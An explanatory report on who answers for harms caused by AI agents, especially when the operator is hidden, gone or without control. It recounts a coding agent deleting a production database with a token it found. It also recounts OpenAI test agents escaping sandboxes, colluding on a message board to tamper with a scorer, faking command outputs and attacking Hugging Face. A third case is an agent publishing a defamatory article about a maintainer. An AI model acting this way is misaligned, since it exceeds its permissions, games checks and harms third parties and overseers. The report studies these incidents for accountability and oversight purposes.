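# Accountability for harms from AI systems with no clearly responsible operator

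## Who is meant to answer for an AI system, and how that person can be missing

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents can send messages, edit websites, spend money and run code, so they can harm people who never chose to deal with them. The person who should answer for such harm is normally the operator, who started the agent and is responsible for directing and stopping it. Sometimes the operator cannot be found, or is known but has no money or has lost control of the agent.

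*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents left more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German wiki about programming, in May and June 2026. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) gives a range of 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months and describes the agents resisting the moderator's attempts to remove their posts. A moderator can delete posts and block accounts, but neither step reveals whose agents wrote them. Two outside researchers linked the edits to OpenAI in late August by searching the open web. OpenAI already knew and had not disclosed it, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). The company has since acknowledged that the agents were its own, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). For weeks, people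 outside OpenAI could not identify the operator, even though it was a wealthy, well-known company that would have been easy to sue.

### The chain of parties

The operator is only one of several parties with some control over an agent. The model developer trains the underlying language model and decides which behaviors to train out of it before release. Whoever writes the agent software, which may be the same company or a volunteer, provides the program that turns the model's text into actions by calling the model repeatedly and connecting it to a browser, an email account or a command line. A hosting company runs the model or rents out the server, and can cut off whichever it provides. The operator picks the goal, the instructions, the tools and the permissions. A user, such as a shopper typing into a store's chatbot, makes requests of a system that someone else operates, and the user controls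 little beyond the wording of those requests.

They differ just as much in what they can know. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' failure modes but not how people will use them. The party using the system understands the use but may not know about the flaws the developer found. Firms in between adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and often have less technical skill than the developer. Some risks come from how the parts interact, so they aren't found in any one party's part and appear only when the system runs. Reed and colleagues conclude that "no single actor in the chain has a complete picture".

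The company that hosts an AI model often holds the only record that ties an agent to a customer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a victim sees the harmful messages or network traffic but not the account behind them. The host can see the account and the text going in and out of the model, but not what the agent does with that text in the world. The paper's example is the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic gave it a standard way to identify OpenAI. The attack was traced to OpenAI only when the two companies' separate investigations met.

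Even that record can be missing when an operator uses an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, alter and run it. An operator who runs the model on their own machines has no outside host that could search its logs or suspend an account. Many operators of open models still rent a host, and Chocron and colleagues argue that even criminals tend to prefer hosted models because they are easy to get and more capable.

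The law has its own names for these roles. The European Union's AI Act calls the party that supplies a system its provider and the party that puts it to use its deployer, which usually means the operator. The fit isn't perfect. A person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer under the Act, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?*, so a hobbyist whose agent harasses a stranger could be an operator in every practical sense and fall outside the legal word. Roles also shift. Under Article 25 of the Act a deployer who substantially modifies a system becomes a provider, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes the lines between parties as often blurry. (Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firms in the middle of the chain, so the word needs checking wherever it turns up.)

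Sources disagree about who in the supply chain should bear most of the responsibility. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argues that for privacy harms it should be the deployer, because the deployer chooses the supplier and controls what data the system accesses, while suppliers know little about the system's purpose. By contrast, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software suppliers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end users who lack practical control, and holds that developers can fix some problems more reliably in the model itself. Both points seem right for different harms. An operator can fix a badly chosen permission but can do little about a tendency in the model that only its developer has seen.

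### What accountability covers

People use the word for at least four things, and an operator can fail at one of them while managing the rest.

To explain what happened, someone must have access to the agent's instructions and logs and be willing to share them. Even a cooperative operator may be unable to explain it, because a language model's account of its own reasoning has, as Reed and colleagues put it, no necessary connection with the truth. Blaming someone means judging that they acted wrongly. Some philosophers argue that AI can open a responsibility gap, where harm is real but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Compensation requires money, which can come from someone who did nothing wrong, such as an insurer. Stopping the system requires a password or control of its power supply, so a host can do it even if they did nothing wrong and have no money for compensation.

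A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, extracted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), comes close to this division. She argues that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and rivers, have worked through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". Questioning yields an explanation, prosecution assigns blame, and replacing an officeholder is one way to stop a course of conduct. Her list leaves out payment. It begins with locating the officeholder, which is a problem for AI agents because some have no identifiable human in that position.

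Courts mostly rely on two rules to decide who pays compensation. Under negligence, people pay for harm that they caused by failing to take reasonable care, which usually means that the harm was foreseeable and their precautions fell short. Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not anyone was careless. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, said that an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible because the owner knew what the tiger could do. This is negligence reasoning, because it depends on what the owner knew and on the unlocked cage. The common law traditionally applies strict liability to people who keep tigers, so they must pay for harm the tiger causes even if they locked the cage.

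Strict liability appeals to people who worry about AI agents because it settles in advance who must pay. Participants at a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) favoured it for that reason, since foreseeability and the "reasonable person" standard may be hard to apply when several parties and a partly autonomous system cause the harm together. But when the operator is missing, strict liability helps only if it also covers someone who can still be found.

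Even a known party may not answer for an AI system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. In almost 45% of them, the developer and the deployer were the same, leaving only one party in the chain, yet these cases made up only 33% of those with any tagged response. Of the tagged responses, 97% did not meet the database's own definition, which requires a public official acknowledgement from whoever allegedly built or deployed the system.

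### Five ways an operator can be missing

The table shows what a victim can usually expect from the operator for each kind of absence, with a note where someone else in the chain might step in.

| The operator is | Explaining | Blame | Compensation | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless a host finds the account |
| Dispersed | In fragments | Fails | Usually fails | One copy at a time |
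| Gone | Only from surviving records | Nobody left to answer | Fails, unless an estate or insurer pays | Fails, unless a host acts |
| Out of reach | Possible | Possible, often only on paper | Fails | Possible if the operator is willing |
| Without control | Partial | Disputed | Works | Fails |

An AI system's operator can be hidden. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only an invented persona. They also describe operators with no bad intent, such as one whose misconfigured price-checking agent overwhelms another company's service. The operator of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer in 2026, also stayed anonymous. All four functions fail while the operator is unknown, but identifying the operator can make them all possible again. Chocron and colleagues concede that ordinary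 investigation can trace individual cases and that human attackers are just as hard to identify, but they worry that agents may produce incidents faster than investigators can work through them one by one.

Responsibility can be **dispersed** among many contributors. For example, thousands of programmers might copy and modify an open model, and one of the versions might give out harmful advice. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent built on code from a worldwide network of contributors manipulates a market. Each contributor can explain part of the agent, but none made the decisive choice. But if one person took the shared code and set it running, that person is the operator, and the other contributors are more like the makers of the agent's parts.

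**The responsible person may be gone.** In a thought experiment by Leibo and colleagues, an agent earns enough to pay for its own server, its owner dies, and years later the agent harms someone. They use this case to argue that a search for a responsible person may find no one. An agent that pays its own way is a self-sovereign agent, and it is also ownerless once no living person or existing organisation owns or directs it. The same problem can arise without a self-sufficient AI, such as when a company dissolves while its prepaid server keeps running, or when the only employee with the password leaves. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) suggests applying strict liability to the party that created what it calls an orphan AI, but this works only while that party still exists.

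An operator can be identified and still be out of reach. Chocron and colleagues cite an incident in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage against roughly thirty targets. Victims of such a campaign may learn who did it but never collect damages. The same is true when a domestic operator is judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too well shielded to pay what a court awards. Leibo and colleagues compare the problem with shipping, where a ship's owner may be foreign or sit behind a web of shell companies. A hostile foreign operator also has no reason to switch the agent off, which an insolvent one can still do.

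The person meant to answer for an AI system may have no control over it. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked servers at Hugging Face, another company. Managers fear a milder loss of control inside their own firms. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners speak of agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to shut them down, and doubt that whoever deploys agents can oversee every one.

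Commentators have drawn nearly opposite lessons from the Hugging Face attack. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard that sorts AI systems as medieval English law sorted canines, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers for them. New York City's chatbot, which wrongly told businesses that they could take a cut of workers' tips, is a Pomeranian, because it is low in risk and has a clear owner. High-risk systems that nobody controls are wolves. If a wolf bites, "there's no one to sue", as one of the three says in an interview published by Harvard University (2026). Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario. Lopez (2026) takes it as evidence for the claim in the title *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, and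 worries instead about agents with no owner. Much of the conflict goes away if the question of who can stop a system is separated from the question of who pays for the harm, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents but could plainly still be sued.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling a system autonomous hides the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They accept that no single party controls every link in the chain and that agents act faster than people can intervene. Their argument applies to all five kinds of absence, because when an operator is missing, somebody else has usually made that possible, perhaps a host that asked for no identification or a developer that released a model without a way to recall it. It is less clear whether the law can hold those people liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI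 Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, above all for model developers.

### Kinds of evidence

Incident reports can establish that a type of harm has happened, but they are poor at showing how often. Allmendinger and colleagues assembled 9,001 incidents from three public databases and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them. Whether the other incidents are recorded depends heavily on what journalists notice. Richards and colleagues found neither a known developer nor a known deployer in 9.4% of their cases. That figure does not measure how often operators are missing, because four-fifths of those cases involved deepfakes, many of them shared anonymously or used by human scammers, and the reports came almost entirely from English-language media. Harms that nobody recognises as the work of an AI are also left out of the count, as the DseWiki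 edits were for months.

Direct observation of deployed agents gives far more detail about a few cases, usually the ones that somebody managed to trace. Experiments can investigate causes by varying one condition at a time, but their setting is artificial. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) includes a case study in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at the request of someone who was not the owner. This shows that such a thing can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

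Philosophical argument can settle whether to look for someone to blame, but not who will pay. Legal analysis shows what existing rules would probably require, and court cases show what judges have ordered. Court cases are a biased sample, though, because a lawsuit normally needs a defendant, so the more completely an operator is missing, the less likely the harm is to reach a judge. Economic models predict how people would behave if they expected to escape detection or payment, but the predictions are only as good as the assumptions about what those people know and want. Tests of technical designs can show that a tracing or shutdown method works, but not that operators and hosts will adopt it. Shipping and other older industries have records of payments made after an owner vanished or went bankrupt, though the comparison is imperfect because a program is much easier to copy than a ship.

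## Incident reports of careless development and deployment

In some well-documented cases, the maker and the operator of a harmful system were both known from the start or soon afterwards. These cases show how much can go wrong even when both are known. Four questions apply to each case: what someone did carelessly, which safeguard was missing, who answered for the harm, and what changed.

### Therac-25

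The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. The strong beam was dangerous if the target was not in its path. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that prevented this, but AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Some of that software was reused from the older machines, where the interlocks had masked its errors. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator entered the code for X-rays by mistake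 and corrected it within about eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the machine was still partly set up for X-rays. It stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and the operator could resume treatment with a single keystroke.

One programmer wrote the software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, and when hospitals reported injuries, the company told them the machine could not have given an overdose. The physicist and the operator at the Tyler hospital found the fault by practising the typing sequence until they could reproduce it.

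Patients and families sued, and AECL settled, so no court decided who was at fault. The programmer left AECL in 1986, and in one of the lawsuits, AECL employees could not describe the programmer's training or experience. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective in 1986. After another overdose in January 1987, it pressed for the machine to be withdrawn from routine use until AECL added independent hardware protection. Leveson and Turner warn against treating one bug as the cause. The last overdose came from a different bug, so even fully fixing the Tyler fault would not have prevented it.

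### The Uber test car and the moral crumple zone

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms, and disabled the car's factory-fitted Volvo emergency braking while their own system was driving.

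Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was the remaining safeguard, but she was looking down at a television programme on a phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, and managers seldom looked at the video of the drivers.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber closed its Arizona programme, resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh with two people in each car, and sold the whole self-driving unit in 2020.

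In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title term for cases where someone is blamed for what an automated system did, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can instead protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame. Elish developed the idea from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which crews had to take over failing automated systems with confusing information.

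The Uber case only partly fits Elish's definition, because Vasquez had more control than the definition suggests. Vasquez had a brake pedal and was paid to watch the road, and the NTSB judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But people watch a machine less closely the longer it runs without failing, and the NTSB faulted Uber for doing too little about this well-known problem. Vasquez was careless in a way Uber should have expected. A company that makes an employee approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day puts that employee in the same position.

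### The deletion of PocketOS's database

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody was in a position to stop it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account of the incident in April 2026.

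By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential failed to work. Without stopping to ask, it looked for another way in and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway, the company hosting PocketOS's data, did not restrict such tokens to one purpose, so this one could also delete storage. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database, apparently assuming that the volume belonged to the test copy. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and it kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. Crane's newest separate copy was three months old.

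Any one of several routine precautions, such as a token that could only manage web addresses, a confirmation step or a backup kept elsewhere, would have prevented the loss or made it trivial. PocketOS, Railway and Cursor's maker each controlled some of these precautions. Crane publicly blamed Railway and Cursor's maker. Meanwhile, the rental firms, which had made none of these decisions, were piecing together bookings from payment records and emails. Railway then recovered the data and changed the deletion command to take effect only after a delay.

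When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a text listing the safety rules it had broken, and news reports treated this as a confession. Like any language model's account of its own reasoning, the text is weak evidence of why the agent acted. It also did not give the rental firms anyone to claim against.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also involved shared credentials and a route that engineers had left open for convenience, but here the operator was OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies in the world. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, computing environments isolated from the internet and from its other systems, and turned off the safeguards its products have so that the results would show the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an experimental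 model that the company did not intend to release.

OpenAI gave outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 agents joined it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked, though the fakes the investigators saw were simple trials that were easy to notice. Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

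The two accounts differ on motive. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to find the solutions online. The investigators found some instances of that, but the motive that appeared most often in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it or tamper with it. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet would not stop an agent from targeting the scorer.

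OpenAI's own chronology is the best evidence of carelessness, because it shows how many warnings came before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get round a block on internet access during training, and began leaving notes for one another | Had unintentionally set at least one task that was impossible without the internet |
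| 26 May | Reached the internet | One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Investigated an alert, then advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Brought down a shared internal service through heavy use | Discovered that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and began rebuilding it |
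| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Had restarted the cybersecurity tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Had not yet detected the attack |
| 17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Gained high-level control of some OpenAI research systems | Followed up an alert, connected it to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

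The decision on 27 June looks worst, because the people who handled that alert already knew that agents in the test were using an improvised message board and moving through the network in unplanned ways. Eight days later their colleagues found a full takeover of an internal service, and two days after that the tests were running again. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the message board's significance at the time. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

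The missing safeguard was monitoring of what the models wrote as they worked. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning, but it had concentrated on agents that its staff used for coding rather than on research tests. It reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, run when it already knew what to look for. METR and Redwood did not check them because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

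KQED reports that Hugging Face had shut the intrusion down days before OpenAI made the connection. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face describes replacing credentials, tightening its controls, hiring forensic specialists and reporting the matter to law enforcement. It also apologised to its users. OpenAI took more than a week to switch everything off, even though it was willing and had full authority over its own machines. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the experimental family of models, but on 29 July they found one version still running.

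### What OpenAI changed

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the first round of changes, announced in August. New monitoring tools are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. On 27 June, the test had carried on unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI also promised to specify who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the monitoring requires 20% more computing during development.

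Much of this depends on models writing down what they are really doing. Fortune cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match its motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions. His answer concerns training methods, so outsiders cannot tell from it how often the monitor misses something.

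The August measures did not keep every model offline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second halt, from 20 September to 1 October, in which the company stopped all training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs with no live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also begun writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The second halt probably shows both that the first fixes partly failed and that the company now stops when it should. Its response did differ from its response in June.

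### California's lawsuit

State officials acted without waiting for these changes. In a letter dated 4 August, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California served one in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

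The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims against the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group, under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it watched its experiments. The complaint also lists other targets, including foreign government health databases. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

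California also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this obstruction claim as central to the case. If the claim is true, a company can publish a long technical report on one incident and still leave a regulator unable to examine the others.

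Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected any suggestion that the agents themselves were to blame. "OpenAI is responsible," he said at a press conference, as Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, also quotes Pusateri's assurance that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general. (Misalignment here means models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend.)

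OpenAI is right that it is not the only lab with this problem. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests after staff gave them internet access by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and eWeek mentions similar disclosures by Meta. But OpenAI could foresee a hazard that every lab has identified, so its reply may help the state's case as much as OpenAI's.

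Both sides agree on much of the chronology but disagree about what a careful company would have concluded from it. In OpenAI's favour, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and the company calls the attack the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its own records of 27 June and 5 July count against it, as do the 80 losses of control, although some of those may have been minor or have happened later. The parties also disagree about how OpenAI discovered that it had lost control. According to the complaint, it learned this from Hugging Face. OpenAI says an alert on its own systems came first, and its staff then contacted Hugging Face and matched the evidence. No court has ruled on any of this. If the state wins, the result would be civil penalties and a court order. The penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover its costs.

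### Safety testing that developers publish

OpenAI's agents were in a laboratory test. The closest thing to an audit of agents that customers can already use is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), in which Leon Staufer, Kevin Feng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no third-party testing for 23. Thirteen of the agents were highly autonomous, and the developers of only four of those had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

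Most of the 30 agents run on a handful of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a company selling an agent may believe that the model's developer has done the testing. But testing a model on its own can miss problems in the setup where the agent runs. In the PocketOS case, it would not have revealed a token with excessive permissions in a customer's files or backups stored beside the data. A company that publishes nothing about its testing may still have tested thoroughly, perhaps staying silent to avoid giving evidence to people who might sue. However, outsiders cannot tell that company from one that never tested, and a person harmed by its agent would have to start a lawsuit to find out.

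### What incident reports leave out

Published incidents lean towards dramatic harm and victims who are willing to speak publicly. The public knows about the PocketOS incident because the company's founder wrote about it. A firm that lost its database and quietly compensated its customers would not appear in any collection of incidents. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. A less open victim might have kept silent, leaving OpenAI with less help in finding the link.

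Most of these accounts come from parties with something at stake. Crane had angry customers, OpenAI had regulators to satisfy, and California is trying to win a case. The NTSB could legally compel Uber to provide evidence, whereas METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to their report as reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, and they state that, apart from what they flag in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI helped decide which questions they could ask. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms and called for "NTSB-level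 access", by legislation if necessary. The criticism seems fair, though without this arrangement the public would have only OpenAI's account of the agents' motives.

Hindsight also distorts these reports. The alert of 27 June stands out because readers know what followed. To judge the staff who let the test continue, a reader would want to know how many similar alerts they had received that month and how many turned out to be harmless.

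The same gap makes it hard to calculate a rate from incidents. More than 80 losses of control would be alarming in a thousand tests but much less so in ten million. One death is too few to estimate a rate for Uber's cars, even though they had driven only about two million miles by the end of 2017 and American drivers as a whole are involved in about one death every hundred million miles. The comparison is also uneven because test drivers do not cover the same roads as everyone else. METR wants AI companies to log every case in which an agent clearly violates its developer's or user's intentions, and to open the most serious cases to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The log would also have to count the runs in which nothing went wrong before anyone could calculate a rate from it.

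## Observations of agents whose operator is hidden or absent

In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking the character of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh had nobody to complain to, whereas California had a company to sue over the attack on Hugging Face. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes the incident in four posts that he wrote while it was still going on.

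The agent went by MJ Rathbun and used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model use tools and work unattended. OpenClaw runs and stores its data on the user's own machine, without a central server, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). So no company behind OpenClaw could look up who was running MJ Rathbun or switch it off.

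### The rejected code and the article

The agent had offered matplotlib a small speed improvement as a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer has to review. It was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue", as Willison (2026) notes. Shambaugh had written up that issue himself. This took him longer than making the change would have, but the project keeps such tasks for beginners who want to learn. matplotlib also requires a human who understands any new code, so he closed the request. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, and would not have accepted it from anyone.)

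The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog. It had researched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, and it accused him of rejecting the code out of insecurity and prejudice. Some details in the article were false. The agent posted an apology within about two days, but it left the article online and kept sending code to other projects.

About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then ran a story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the story and admitted the error, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to be angry with and the publication had a reputation to lose. MJ Rathbun's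 operator was anonymous, so their reputation was not at risk.

### The operator's statement

The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, submit fixes, blog often about its work and schedule its own tasks. Their messages were mostly five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the article or reading it in advance. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional".

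The operator also published the agent's plain-English personality file, SOUL.md. It describes the agent as "a scientific programming God" with strong opinions, and includes instructions to champion free speech and not to back down when it is right. Its one rule is not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. People who want a model to misbehave usually need a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt designed to get around its safety training, and he found no sign of one.

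If the statement is true, the operator was not malicious but was still careless. They let the agent publish anything about other people, told it not to ask first, and read the results afterwards. They never explained why they kept it running for six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in the experiment to stop it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

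Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The operator shut the agent down, but also deleted the virtual machine and the server it had run on, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", in the words of a notice on the agent's GitHub profile quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* The deletion probably destroyed the best evidence of who was behind the article, which was the messages between the operator and the agent.

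### What the activity log proves

Some of the evidence does not depend on the operator. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed how to extract MJ Rathbun's activity from GitHub, and Shambaugh plotted it. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. The article went up 8 hours in. Hardly anyone could keep that up by hand, so software must have produced most of the activity. The agent also researched and wrote posts of about a thousand words one after another, faster than a person could.

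The log does not show who decided that there should be an article. Writing it took only an hour or two of the 59 hours, Shambaugh said in an interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, and somebody could have been steering the agent for part of the time. GitHub records only what an account does in public, not what the operator typed to the agent in private, so the log would be the same whether or not the operator had told the agent to retaliate.

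Most of the evidence on that question comes from the operator. The personality file they published matches a copy that the agent posted, except that the agent's copy lacks the last several lines. Shambaugh counts the match in favour of the operator's story, but it is weak support because the operator could post to the agent's blog and so could have put the same text in both places. It is unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. But the phrase "Your a scientific programming God!" reads like human typing. The file also included an instruction to inform the user of any change, so an operator who read the agent's messages should have known about its edits.

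Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He argues that which of these happened matters less than people think, because a cheap tool for anonymous harassment is dangerous either way. That seems right about the danger, but the distinction matters a lot for accountability. Someone who orders an attack is plainly to blame, whereas blaming someone who merely failed to watch the agent requires an argument about how closely they should have been watching.

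The operator also claimed to have switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. No provider has publicly confirmed this. If true, it weakens the safeguard that Chocron and colleagues emphasise, the host's record linking an agent to a customer. Each provider would have had a record of only part of the work, most of which would have looked like routine programming. But each would probably also have had an account or a payment on file, and any one of these might have identified the customer. Switching providers therefore makes harm harder to notice, but it may do little to hide the operator once somebody is looking.

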